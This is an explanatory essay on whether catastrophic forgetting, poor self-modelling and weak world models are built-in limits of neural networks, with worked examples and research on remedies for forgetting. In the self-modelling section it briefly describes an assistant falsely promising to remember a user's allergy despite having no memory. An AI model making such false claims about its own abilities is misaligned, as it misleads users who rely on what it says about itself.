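# Catastrophic forgetting, poor self-modelling and weak mental modelling as limits on early AGI

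## The three weaknesses and what it means to call them built in

Catastrophic forgetting, poor self-modelling and weak mental modelling are three weaknesses that critics of deep learning often trace to its basic design. A neural network tends to lose old skills when it learns new ones, it holds little reliable information about itself, and its internal models of the world and of other people fail in unexpected ways. If these flaws come from the design, the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can do) will probably have them too, and more data or bigger computers won't help. If they come instead from how developers train and run their models, developers can fix them, perhaps quite soon.

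### How a network learns, and when it stops

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function to the next layer. The network learns its weights during training. It receives an example and produces an output, and a loss function (also called an objective function) measures the gap between that output and the desired one as a single number, the loss *L*. Backpropagation then calculates, layer by layer, how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: *w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the size of the step. The loss is calculated only from the current examples, so nothing in this rule protects what the network learned from earlier ones.

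Today's language models are usually trained in stages. The longest is pre-training, which uses self-supervised learning, in which the system predicts hidden parts of its input from the visible parts (Dawid and LeCun, 2023, *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*). For a language model, the hidden part is the next token, a word or a piece of one. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model tries things out, and a score for the result determines how its weights change. Dawid and LeCun put the information in one training sample at millions of bits for self-supervised learning, between ten and ten thousand for labelled examples, and a few bits for reinforcement learning. On those figures, most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training and the later stages mainly reshape its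 behaviour, though all the stages change the same weights.

After training, the developer usually freezes the model, which means its weights no longer change once it is in use. A frozen model can still read and use new material in its context window, the text it can take in at one time, without any change to its weights. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) notes that many current systems learn only during training or in context.

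Developers freeze a model's weights mostly for practical reasons. One set of weights can serve millions of users at once, and a developer that tests a fixed version knows what it is releasing. Letting users train the model is also risky. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) recalls Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which very quickly began expressing Nazi views in 2016 after malicious users fed it bad data. These reasons don't make it impossible for a network to keep learning while in use.

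### What each weakness is

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier skills or knowledge when a network trains on something new. For example, a company might fine-tune a general assistant on its insurance contracts, then find that the assistant can no longer translate the letters it handled well a month before. This forgetting is the main obstacle to continual learning, which means learning from a stream of experience without losing earlier knowledge and skills.

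Freezing a model's weights prevents this kind of forgetting but also prevents lasting learning, so it replaces a memory failure with a learning failure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says a system has a learning failure if it recalls its stored facts but cannot update them, and a memory failure if it learned something and later lost it.

Poor self-modelling concerns the self-model, a system's internal representation of its own abilities, knowledge, states and likely behaviour. A user mentions a nut allergy, and the assistant promises to bear it in mind next week, although it has no store in which to keep the fact. The missing memory is one defect and the false promise is another. (An assistant that can't remember anything, and tells the user so, has a perfectly good self-model on this point.)

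Mental modelling means building and running internal models of the outside world and of other minds. A world model represents how an environment is arranged and how it changes when one acts in it. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and will do. An assistant planning a surprise party needs a world model to predict that an ice-cream cake will melt if left in a parked car all afternoon, and theory of mind to recognise that copying the guest of honour in on the invitation would reveal the surprise.

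### Where the claim comes from

The case for putting the world and other minds under one heading comes from developmental psychology, as Lake, Ullman and colleagues present it in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016; journal version 2017). They point out that infants track objects and discount physically impossible paths, and also treat other people as having goals and beliefs. Both are causal models that a child has early and then uses to learn everything else faster. Lake and colleagues contrast this kind of learning, in which the learner builds models to explain, imagine and plan, with pattern recognition, in which the learner looks for features that predict a label or a reward. They thought the large networks of the day mostly did pattern recognition.

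Their most vivid evidence comes from Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops across moving ice floes to build an igloo. A network called DQN learned the game from the pixels and the score over some 924 hours of play, but reached less than 10% of human-level performance. A professional player had about two hours of practice. A later variant of the network eventually reached 83% of the professional's score, but after its first two hours it was below 3.5%, which is close to random play. People can also try for a new goal as soon as they are asked, such as finishing with the lowest possible score or beating a friend by just a little, whereas the network would need retraining.

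One of the essay's reviewers objected that the comparison was unfair, since people come to Frostbite with years of related experience and DQN started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was another way of putting their point. But if prior experience explains a good part of the gap, then giving a network prior experience might close that part, and pre-training is an attempt to do this. Lake and colleagues also expected that future networks might have intuitive physics and theory of mind, whether engineers built these in or the networks learned them. So the essay is a criticism of the networks of 2016, though people sometimes cite it as if it claimed a permanent limit on neural networks.

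LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, is more specific about what is missing. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while driving systems need enormous amounts of data and millions of simulated trials and are still less reliable. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggests that the difference may lie in world models, and proposes a six-module architecture built around one. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts where they would lead, and a cost module scores the predicted outcome. A short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task. The agent searches for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, carries out its first step, and repeats the process.

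LeCun gives two reasons to doubt that scaling up language models would achieve the same result. First, these models work on tokens and represent uncertainty as a list of probabilities over a finite vocabulary. This works for words but not for video, where nobody can list every possible next frame. Second, the models have no internal variables standing for alternative interpretations or courses of action, so they have nothing to search over when a task requires planning.

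These claims are about architecture, as they must be to show that a weakness is built in, but such claims are easy to overstate. For instance, Dawid and LeCun listed a constant number of computational steps between input and output as a limit of most current systems. This is true for a single token, but a model that writes out intermediate steps before answering makes many passes through the same network, so it can use more computation on a harder problem without a change of architecture.

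Sublime, a computer scientist in Paris, goes furthest of the three, and argues that deep networks are a poor basis for AGI altogether. (AAAI, one of the field's main conferences, reprinted Sublime's abstract in 2025.) The argument has three parts:

- A network's input and output layers are fixed. It can only take in and give out what its designers provided for, and any change to the architecture means training from scratch.
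- Gradient learning needs an objective function with a derivative. Many worthwhile tasks have no obvious one, training may settle on a mediocre solution, and hard rules and symbolic knowledge have no place in the process.
- For a fixed architecture and problem, the gain from further training shrinks towards zero, so repeated rounds of self-training cannot produce an explosion of intelligence.

The point about interfaces seems the weakest part of the claim, because a fixed format can still be used for many things. For example, a system that reads and writes text can operate any tool that accepts text.

 

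Not every change means starting over, either. Engineers reuse trained parts in larger networks, as Sublime's account of encoders describes, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) suggests a small add-on module that keeps adjusting a model's weights to take in new experience. The claim about shrinking gains is plausible, but Sublime states it as a known property without deriving it. The claim also leaves open how high the ceiling is.

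LeCun and Sublime also disagree about the cause. Sublime blames gradient learning, while LeCun keeps it and wants every module of the new architecture to be differentiable so that gradients can flow through it. Neither says much about self-models. Sublime treats self-awareness as an optional property of AGI, and LeCun tentatively links self-monitoring to the configurator, which he calls the most mysterious part of the proposal. The claim that poor self-modelling is built in therefore has much less argument behind it than the same claim about weak world models.

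*Optimisation Is Not What You Need* (Ibias, 2025) attempts to prove that any method which learns by adjusting weights to reduce a loss must forget when it trains on a different problem. The intuition is reasonable, because the old solution is stored in the weights, and changing them to solve a new problem degrades it. A lookup table avoids this by giving each new fact its own row, but it can't generalise to inputs it has never seen.

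A network with two weights is enough to show that the proof fails. Let the output be *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and suppose that training on the input (1, 0) with target 2 has produced the weights (2, 0). Now train on (0, 1) with target 3. Because the first input is zero, gradient descent changes only *w*₂, and the weights become (2, 3). The network now gives 3 for the new input and still gives 2 for the old one, even though its weights have changed. Ibias wrongly infers that because the two solutions differ, they differ on every input.

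Forgetting does appear if the new example overlaps with the old one. If training starts again from (2, 0) on the input (1, 1) with target 3, gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at (2.5, 0.5), so the old input now gives 2.5 instead of 2. Yet the weights (2, 1) would have fitted both examples, and training that alternates between them finds those weights. The forgetting therefore came from learning the examples one after the other, not from a lack of capacity. Ibias's definition would count this drift as catastrophic forgetting because it includes any change in an old output, however small, but the term usually means an abrupt and drastic loss. These examples show only that forgetting isn't a logical consequence of having weights, not that it is easy to avoid in a network with billions of weights and heavily overlapping tasks.

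Recent papers still make this complaint. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that current models still can't learn as humans do, and *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds many systems still limited in lasting memory, long-term adaptation and self-monitoring. These claims describe gaps in existing systems but don't establish what causes them.

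### Four questions for any such claim

A design-level limit is a weakness that follows from a system's architecture or learning rule, so that more data, more scale or different training does not remove it. Four questions help to decide whether a given weakness is one:

1. Design: does the weakness follow from the architecture or the learning rule?
2. Scale: does it persist as models grow?
3. Training: does it persist under different training?
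4. Scaffold: can a scaffold, meaning software around the model such as notes, search, memory stores and checking loops, supply what is missing?

A weakness is a design-level limit only if the answers to the design, scale and training questions are all yes. The scaffold question is about how much the limit matters in practice, since a real limit can matter little if cheap software makes up for it.

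Take a simple case. A country held an election yesterday, and a frozen model can't name the winner.

A frozen model's ignorance of a recent election result is not built into its design, because the same network with the same learning rule could have learned the result if its training data had included it. The ignorance does persist under scaling, since a model ten times larger, trained on the same data, would not know the result either. Persistence under scaling therefore doesn't prove a deep flaw, though people often take it as proof. Whether different training would fix the problem depends on what changes. A later cut-off date for the data only moves the problem to a later election. Training every night would mostly remove it, but then the model is no longer frozen, and each update puts older knowledge at risk.

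A scaffold deals with the election quite well. A search tool fetches a news report into the context window, and the model answers from it. But this depends on self-modelling, because a model that doesn't recognise that its information may be out of date will name the previous winner without searching. The fact is also lost when the window empties, unless other software saves it. *A Definition of AGI* calls such arrangements "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a serious weakness, and scores long-term memory storage near zero for the models of its time. That objection is fair if the question is whether the model has learned anything, but it may not matter to someone who just wants to know who won.

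So the ignorance is a limit of deployment. It comes from how the developer runs the model, and a search tool may be enough to remove it. A limit of training comes from the data or the objective. For example, if training rewarded confident guesses but never rewarded admitting ignorance, the remedy is another round of training with different rewards. Fixing a limit of architecture would take a different kind of network and probably a new pre-training run. These repairs differ greatly in cost and delay, so it matters which kind of limit a critic has shown.

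The levels do affect one another. Developers freeze their models partly because training them on new material by gradient descent can overwrite what they learned before. So even the ignorance about the election, which looks like a deployment choice, results partly from the learning rule.

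## Measuring how much a network forgets

The two-weight network used as a counterexample to Ibias's proof was a single unit. It lost an old answer when the new input overlapped with the old one. A second pair of tasks for the same unit shows how large such a loss is.

Task A is to output 1 for the input (1, 0), and training on it produces the weights (1, 0). Task B is to output 0 for the input (0.6, 0.8), but the unit initially outputs 0.6. Gradient descent on B can only move the weights along B's input, so it subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and stops at (0.64, −0.48), where the output on B is 0. This lowers the output on A from 1 to 0.64.

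When the inputs have length 1, as these do, the answer on A changes by the correction on B multiplied by the dot product of the two inputs. The correction here is 0.6 in size and the dot product is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the answer on A falls by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Inputs at right angles have a dot product of zero, so the earlier pair, (1, 0) and (0, 1), caused no forgetting. If B's input were (0.96, 0.28), which is nearly the same as A's, the answer on A would fall to 0.08.

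As before, the network forgets because it trains on A and B in sequence, not because it lacks capacity, since the weights (1, −0.75) give 1 on A and 0 on B. If training returns to A and then to B again, the answer on A ends at 0.87 instead of 0.64. Another round brings it to 0.95, and the weights approach (1, −0.75).

Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, looked for a similar overlap in Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion weights. They estimated how much each weight contributed to the model's output, then listed the most important weights for summarising text and for completing code. When they trained a separate copy on each task, the two lists had little in common. When they trained one copy on summarising and then on code, the lists overlapped much more. Learning code is therefore likely to change weights that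 summarising depends on. This doesn't prove that the overlap caused the harm, because sharing a weight can also help both tasks.

### From test scores to a forgetting figure

To measure forgetting over a series of tasks, a tester trains the model on one task at a time and tests it on all of them after each stage. Let *a*(*i*, *j*) be the accuracy on task *j* after stage *i*, and let *T* be the number of tasks. Researchers commonly summarise the results in three figures:

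- Average accuracy = (1/*T*) Σ *a*(*T*, *j*), where the sum covers all *T* tasks. This is the model's average score at the end.
- Backward transfer = (1/(*T* − 1)) Σ [*a*(*T*, *j*) − *a*(*j*, *j*)], where the sum covers every task except the last. It compares the final score on each task with the score just after the model learned it, so a negative value means forgetting.
- Forgetting measure = (1/(*T* − 1)) Σ [max *a*(*i*, *j*) − *a*(*T*, *j*)], where the sum again leaves out the last task and the maximum covers all stages before the last. It compares the final score with the best one the model ever had.

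An invented set of results shows how they differ.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 80% | 20% | 15% |
| After stage 2 | 90% | 88% | 20% |
| After stage 3 | 75% | 70% | 85% |

Average accuracy is 76.7%. Backward transfer is −11.5 points, the average of −5 and −18. The forgetting measure is 16.5 points, the average of 15 and 18. It is larger in magnitude than backward transfer because learning task 2 raised the model's accuracy on task 1, and the model later lost that gain as well. Average accuracy alone can't show forgetting, since a model that learned every task to 76.7% and forgot nothing would have the same average.

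### The founding experiments

McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 that new learning can completely disrupt old learning in a network. Earlier researchers knew of the effect but often described it as mild. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes how McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 sums that add one to a digit, or a digit to one, until it got every answer right. They then trained it on the 17 corresponding sums with two. Within five rounds, accuracy on the old sums fell to 20%. After five more it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. The inputs 3 + 1 and 3 + 2 share a digit but need different answers, which is the kind of overlap that does the most damage in the two-weight example.

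People forget more gradually. In an experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as *dax* with *regal*, and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the old pairs faded slowly. McCloskey and Cohen later gave a network a similar task, and it forgot the old pairs abruptly.

Sudden forgetting may also occur in animals. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. Having learned the 40-second interval before did not help them relearn it faster. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly, so learning the tasks together prevented forgetting, as it did in the two-weight unit.

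Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested networks that studied items one after another and later had to tell them from new ones. The networks rapidly forgot items they had learned well. More training did not steadily improve their ability to tell studied items from new ones, and sometimes made it worse. Testing only the studied items would miss this second problem, because a network that treats everything as familiar gets all of them right.

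These results are an extreme case of the stability-plasticity dilemma, the problem of how a memory can take in new information without damaging what it already holds. A network generalises well because it stores everything in one shared set of weights, but this sharing also means that new learning can disturb old learning. Most early remedies reduced the overlap between the network's internal representations, which sometimes made generalisation worse.

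Researchers already disagreed in the early 1990s about whether catastrophic forgetting was inherent to neural networks. Kortge argued in 1990 that the backpropagation rule caused it, not the architecture, and reduced the forgetting with a modified rule. McRae and Hetherington found in 1993 that interference disappeared if they first trained the network on random examples from a highly structured domain. Language models get an enormous amount of such training, so this result gives some reason to hope that they would forget less.

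### What further training does to language models

Language models still forget. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, took models with 1 to 7 billion weights and trained them on five writing tasks in a row, starting with simplifying text and ending with composing headlines. After each task they tested the models' general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Their forgetting figure, FG, is a percentage. For each test and each stage, they calculated (*R*₀ − *R*ₘ)/*R*₀, where *R*₀ is the original score and *R*ₘ the score after *m* tasks, and then averaged the results. The general-knowledge scores include these:

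| Model | Score before | Score after five tasks | FG |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 1.1 billion weights | 27.19% | 23.84% | 9.54% |
| BLOOMZ, 7.1 billion | 33.08% | 25.61% | 18.37% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 37.27% | 24.05% | 34.57% |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 39.29% | 29.88% | 18.14% |

Luo and colleagues report that forgetting gets worse as models grow within this range, and suggest that the larger ones may have more to lose. The scores fit that explanation, because the knowledge test gives four options per question and guessing scores 25%. The smallest BLOOMZ model started only two points above that, so it had almost nothing to forget, while the larger BLOOMZ and LLaMA both fell to about 25%. These figures are therefore poor evidence that larger models are inherently more forgetful.

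Alpaca, a version of LLaMA already trained to follow a wide range of instructions, has about half of LLaMA's FG. Luo and colleagues conclude that such training gives some protection. But their own results don't show this protection for every model. BLOOMZ, which had general instruction training, has a higher FG than BLOOM, which had none (18.37% against 13.54%).

### Knowledge that survives but no longer comes out

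A model that scores no better than guessing on a task it learned earlier may still have the knowledge the task requires. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) use "spurious forgetting" for cases where a model keeps its knowledge but stops applying it to the task.

To test for this, the researchers needed facts that a model could learn only from their data, so they invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other details. They trained a new model on text about 100,000 of these people, then trained it to answer questions about them. After that, they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its earlier training.

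Within 150 training steps on the new people, accuracy on the old ones dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy there returned to 96%, even when the retraining came after all the training on new people. Nobody can work out one invented person's birthday from another's, so the retraining can't have taught the model the facts it was tested on, and it must have kept nearly all of them.

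The same thing seems to happen outside the laboratory set-up. When Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on eight varied tasks in turn, its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and then recovered while it was learning a later task.

They traced the sudden drop to the first steps of new training, which largely undid the weight changes that had taught the model to answer the old questions. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) offers a further explanation of why the damage is so easy to reverse. It argues that the link between a task and the stored knowledge typically covers only the first few tokens of an answer. If that is right, a tester can easily check whether the knowledge survives by supplying the opening words of the correct answer and seeing whether the model can finish it.

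### When a model runs out of room

Some forgetting is real. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to find out when it is unavoidable by separating two possible causes: a lack of capacity and the way the developer trains the model.

Language models typically store about 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights can hold at most about 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues trained such a model on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 tokens per weight, which filled nearly all its capacity. They compared it with a model trained on only 20 tokens per weight. They then trained both models on Spanish, penalizing each for changing its predictions on text it had generated itself. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained model lost some English with every gain in Spanish.

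When a model has spare capacity, the learning rate (the step size *η*) strongly affects how much it forgets. Smaller steps cause less forgetting, but the model needs proportionally more of them to learn the new material. In experiments, rehearsing the model's own generated text removed most of this trade-off.

Marek and colleagues also found that larger models forget less than smaller ones when both start from the same pre-training loss. This comparison is fairer than the one between BLOOMZ models, where the larger ones started with better scores. Neither cause of forgetting therefore looks like a design-level limit, because a bigger model eases the shortage of room and different training prevents most of the remaining forgetting. However, the evidence comes mainly from very small models. Nearly all had 46 million weights or fewer, only one had about a billion, and most had to learn just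 one new task.

Limited capacity could still matter in practice. Developers often train small models for far longer than is efficient, because small models are cheap to run afterwards, and some have used as many as 60,000 training tokens per weight. Models trained this way are the most likely to have little capacity left.

### Words that the new data never use

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trace much of the forgetting to the output embeddings, the vectors a language model keeps for each token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each output embedding by a vector *h* that represents the text so far, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The gradient for token *t* is (*p* − 1)*h* if *t* is the correct next token and *ph* if it isn't, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. Training therefore raises the score of the correct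 token and lowers the scores of all the others.

When a model that knows English is trained on Korean text, most English tokens are hardly ever the correct answer, so training almost always lowers their scores. The gradients that do this are tiny but point in much the same direction. They would do little harm under plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, a variant that divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. A weight with tiny but consistent gradients therefore moves about as far as one with large gradients.

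Adam adds a small constant, *ε*, to the number it divides by. If a weight's gradients have a typical size of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and *ε* has its default value of 10⁻⁸, the weight takes about 83% of a full step. If *ε* is 10⁻⁴, it takes about 0.05%. Han and colleagues raised *ε* for the output embeddings only, which kept the neglected tokens' embeddings nearly still while the rest of the network learned as before.

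They measured forgetting as the average rise in the loss on older kinds of text:

forgetting = (1/*n*) Σ [*L*(after) − *L*(before)], where the sum covers *n* kinds of text.

Training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, on Korean raised this loss by 0.629, so the probability it gave the correct next token fell, on a geometric average, to about 53% of its old value. With the larger *ε*, the loss rose by only 0.202, and the probability fell to about 82% of its old value. Across seven stable settings, with models of 410 million to 12 billion weights, using the larger *ε* removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting, generally without making the models worse at learning Korean. Results for the smallest of these models were erratic, with reductions ranging from 4.6% to 46.6% in one set of six runs.

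A developer can get some warning of forgetting before training starts. Han and colleagues measured how often the correct token in the old text was one that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For a model with 410 million weights, the share was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. Forgetting rose in the same order, from 0.043 to 0.080 to 0.657. The count predicts which new data will make a given model forget more, but not how much it will forget.

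How well the remedy works depends heavily on the data. When Han and colleagues trained models on ordinary English instructions, which contain few unfamiliar words, the remedy removed only about 6% to 15% of the forgetting, and most of the damage was deeper in the network. Zheng and colleagues had located the problem mainly in the bottom layers, nearest the input, so forgetting probably doesn't happen in any single place.

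Han and colleagues tried to repair the model after training by raising the English tokens' lowered scores, but recovered less than 5% of the loss because other changes in the same embeddings had compensated for the drift. They edited the weights directly instead of retraining on old examples, so their result doesn't settle whether the knowledge was still there.

### Telling a changed format from lost knowledge

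Suppose a newspaper fine-tunes an assistant to write headlines and then retests it on geography. Asked for the capital of Australia, the assistant replies "Canberra Confirmed as Australian Capital". The marking program accepts only "Canberra", so the answer gets no points. After a few hundred such questions, the tester reports that the assistant has forgotten its geography, although only the style of its answers has changed.

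Even a direct measurement of loss can overstate forgetting. In experiments by Marek and colleagues, each training text began with a marker that identified its source. They point out that a general-purpose marker would not have indicated which kind of text followed, so the loss would have risen even if the model had forgotten nothing.

A tester can rule out such mistakes in four steps, starting with the cheapest:

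1. Read some of the wrong answers and mark them for meaning, not exact wording.
2. Repeat the test with the original prompt format and a few examples of the expected kind of answer. This changes no weights, so if the model now gives a fact that the examples don't contain, it still had the knowledge.
3. Retrain a copy of the model briefly on half of the old data and test it on the other half.
4. Give the same retraining to a comparable model that never learned the old material, and compare the two.

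Comparing how quickly the retrained model and a model starting fresh learn matters most for skills such as translation. Training on half of the translation questions can help a model with the other half, so a good score after retraining may just mean that the model has learned to translate again. Invented birthdays don't have this problem, because training on half of them can't help with the rest.

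In 1989, Hetherington and Seidenberg introduced relearning time as a measure of forgetting in neural networks, borrowing the idea from Ebbinghaus's work on human memory. Earlier experiments had counted an item as forgotten if the network's output differed too much from the original answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that networks which seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly. Later researchers found cases where relearning was slow, and in those the knowledge had probably been lost.

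## Updating the weights without losing what was learned

To learn task B without forgetting task A, the two-weight unit needs some information about A while it trains on B. A developer can supply it by replaying old data or by protecting the weights that A depends on. The developer can also avoid most of the conflict by giving B its own weights or by choosing training examples that change the model less.

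### Replaying old data

*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposed that the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting by having two memory systems. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly and then replays it many times. The neocortex learns slowly from these replays, which are mixed with older material. Developers who use replay in machine learning borrow this mixing by keeping a sample of the old training data and adding some of it to the new data.

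For the two-weight unit, replay means alternating between A and B, which gradually repaired the answer on A. Each cycle after the first multiplies the remaining error by 0.36, the square of the dot product of the two inputs, and the fifth cycle brings the error below 0.01. With the nearly identical inputs (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28), the factor would be about 0.92, and reaching the same accuracy would take 57 cycles. Replay works in both cases, but it's slow when similar inputs need different answers.

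Large models can keep most of what they learned with fairly little replay. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ibrahim and colleagues continued the pre-training of models with 405 million and 10 billion weights. They raised the learning rate again and mixed a small amount of the original text into the new text. The models learned the new material with almost no loss on the old. OpenAI did something similar in 2022 with InstructGPT, whose largest version had 175 billion weights. Training on human preferences had made the model worse at some standard language tests, and mixing in pre-training data reduced the damage.

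A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model usually doesn't have the original training data. The model can generate its own replay data, as in Marek and colleagues' experiments, but someone still has to choose which skills that data should cover. Nobody can list everything a language model can do, so it matters whether rehearsing a few skills protects the others.

In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. A frozen copy of the model wrote questions and answers in the style of four standard tests, including tests of general knowledge and school maths. Cho and colleagues mixed this material into training on a new task, judging the stance of Chinese texts, and measured accuracy on four other tests not used for rehearsal. Without rehearsal, accuracy on those tests fell by an average of 4.34 points. When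 the model rehearsed only one skill, it still fell by 3.99 points. When the model rehearsed all four, accuracy rose by 1.07 points, about the same as the gain from replaying real examples (0.86). The model improved by nearly 28 points on the new task in every case, so rehearsal had little effect on how well it learned that task.

When replay takes the place of new examples, the model learns less from the new data. In another experiment, Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 medical questions with replay examples. The largest drop on a held-out test shrank from 1.56 to 0.68 points, but the gain in medicine also shrank, from 1.17 to 0.49. These are small differences averaged over two training runs. A developer can often avoid this trade-off by adding replay examples to the full set of new data, which takes more computing time.

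The same study found losses that even comparing average scores before and after training would not reveal. After one round of medical training without replay, average accuracy on the held-out tests rose by 0.05 percentage points. But the model now got 3.56% of all the questions wrong after previously getting them right, while another 3.61% went from wrong to right. Someone who relies on a model for particular jobs should compare its answers question by question before and after an update.

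### Protecting the weights that matter

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which makes important weights harder to change. After task A, the developer records every weight and estimates how much A depends on it. Training on B then minimises

*L*(B) + (*λ*/2) Σ *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)², where the sum covers all the weights.

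Here *L*(B) is the loss on B, *w*ᵢ is the current value of a weight, *a*ᵢ is its value after task A, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. *F*ᵢ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. It is large if a small change in the weight would greatly alter the model's predictions on A. For the two-weight unit, with half the squared error as the loss, *F*ᵢ is the square of the matching number in A's input.

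EWC solves the original example exactly. A's input is (1, 0), so the penalty holds the first weight at 1 and leaves the second free to change. Training on B moves the second weight to −0.75, which makes both answers right.

If we swap the inputs, task A is to output 1 for (0.6, 0.8) and task B is to output 0 for (1, 0). The unit starts with the weights (0.6, 0.8), which do task A perfectly. With *λ* = 1, training on B moves the weights to about (0.16, 0.8), so the answer on B is 0.16 instead of 0 and the answer on A is 0.74 instead of 1. A stronger penalty reduces the error on A but increases it on B. With *λ* = 10, the answer on A is 0.92 and the answer on B is 0.47.

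The weights (0, 1.25) would satisfy both tasks. To get there, the second weight has to rise as the first falls, because A depends only on their combination, 0.6*w*₁ + 0.8*w*₂. The diagonal penalty treats each weight separately, so it holds the second weight at 0.8. The full Fisher matrix would capture the combination and lead to the exact answer here, but it has one entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. The diagonal version needs only two extra numbers per weight, plus some data from A to estimate the importance. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used it to train one network on a series of Atari games, although the network scored lower than separate networks trained on one game each.

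Orthogonal gradient descent, one of the gradient-based methods that Hou and colleagues list, handles the swapped example better. It stores the directions in which a change would affect A and removes any movement along them from every update for B. B's updates lie along (1, 0). Removing the part along A's input leaves them along (0.64, −0.48), and moving along this line takes the weights from (0.6, 0.8) straight to (0, 1.25). A unit with two weights then has no free direction left for a third task. A large network has far more directions, but a long series of tasks can still use them up.

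### Giving new tasks weights of their own

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, froze a trained network and added a new column of units for each new task, with connections that let the new column reuse what the old ones compute. Performance on old tasks can't drop, because none of their weights change. But the network grows with every task, and choosing the right column requires knowing which task is being performed.

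Low-rank adapters make the additions much smaller. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze each weight matrix *W* and trained two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the layer uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8 has 65,536, about 0.4% as many. A developer can keep a separate adapter for each customer or task and load whichever is needed.

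In the two-weight example, the developer can freeze the weights at (1, 0), which solve task A, and train a separate correction of (−0.36, −0.48) for task B. The unit then outputs 0 on B with the correction switched on, and still outputs 1 on A with it switched off. If the system leaves the correction on by mistake, the output on A drops to 0.64, just as it did after ordinary training. Separate weights therefore preserve what was learned, but the system has to choose the right ones for each task. Forgetting returns if the developer trains one shared adapter on task after task or merges each adapter into the main weights.

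Mixture-of-experts models have a similar weakness. They contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small trained gate that picks a few of them for each input. Adding experts makes room for new tasks, but the gate has to learn when to use them. *CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gate can also forget, since it too is a set of weights.

CRAFT freezes the model's weights and uses no trained gate. It learns small edits to the hidden states, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. After a short warm-up on a new task, the system compares how that task and earlier tasks change the model's outputs, then assigns the new task to the most similar group or starts a new one. Tasks in a group share most of their edits, but each also has a small private part that later tasks can't overwrite. After training, the system merges the new shared edits into the old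 ones with weight *h*/(*h* + *k*), where *k* measures how far the new task moved the outputs and *h* is a constant. The new edits get a weight of one half when *k* equals *h*, and one quarter when *k* equals 3*h*.

Hossen and colleagues report less forgetting with CRAFT than with strong adapter-based methods on two series of tasks. They acknowledge that their theory has a gap, because CRAFT measures drift on the new task's data, while forgetting depends on what happens to the old tasks' prompts. When nobody labels the task, CRAFT identifies it by averaging over several prompts from that task, which suits a large batch of invoices better than a chat in which the user switches from a poem to a tax return.

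### Training on the model's own answers

Fine-tuning usually teaches a model to imitate answers that someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning trains it on answers it generates itself (on-policy training). In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on a 3-billion-weight language model learning maths, chemistry or tool use, and on a 7-billion-weight robot-control model. They trained dozens of models with different settings so that they could compare those that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left older skills nearly intact. Imitation could not reach the same scores on the new task without losing older skills, and the loss was worst when the new task was maths.

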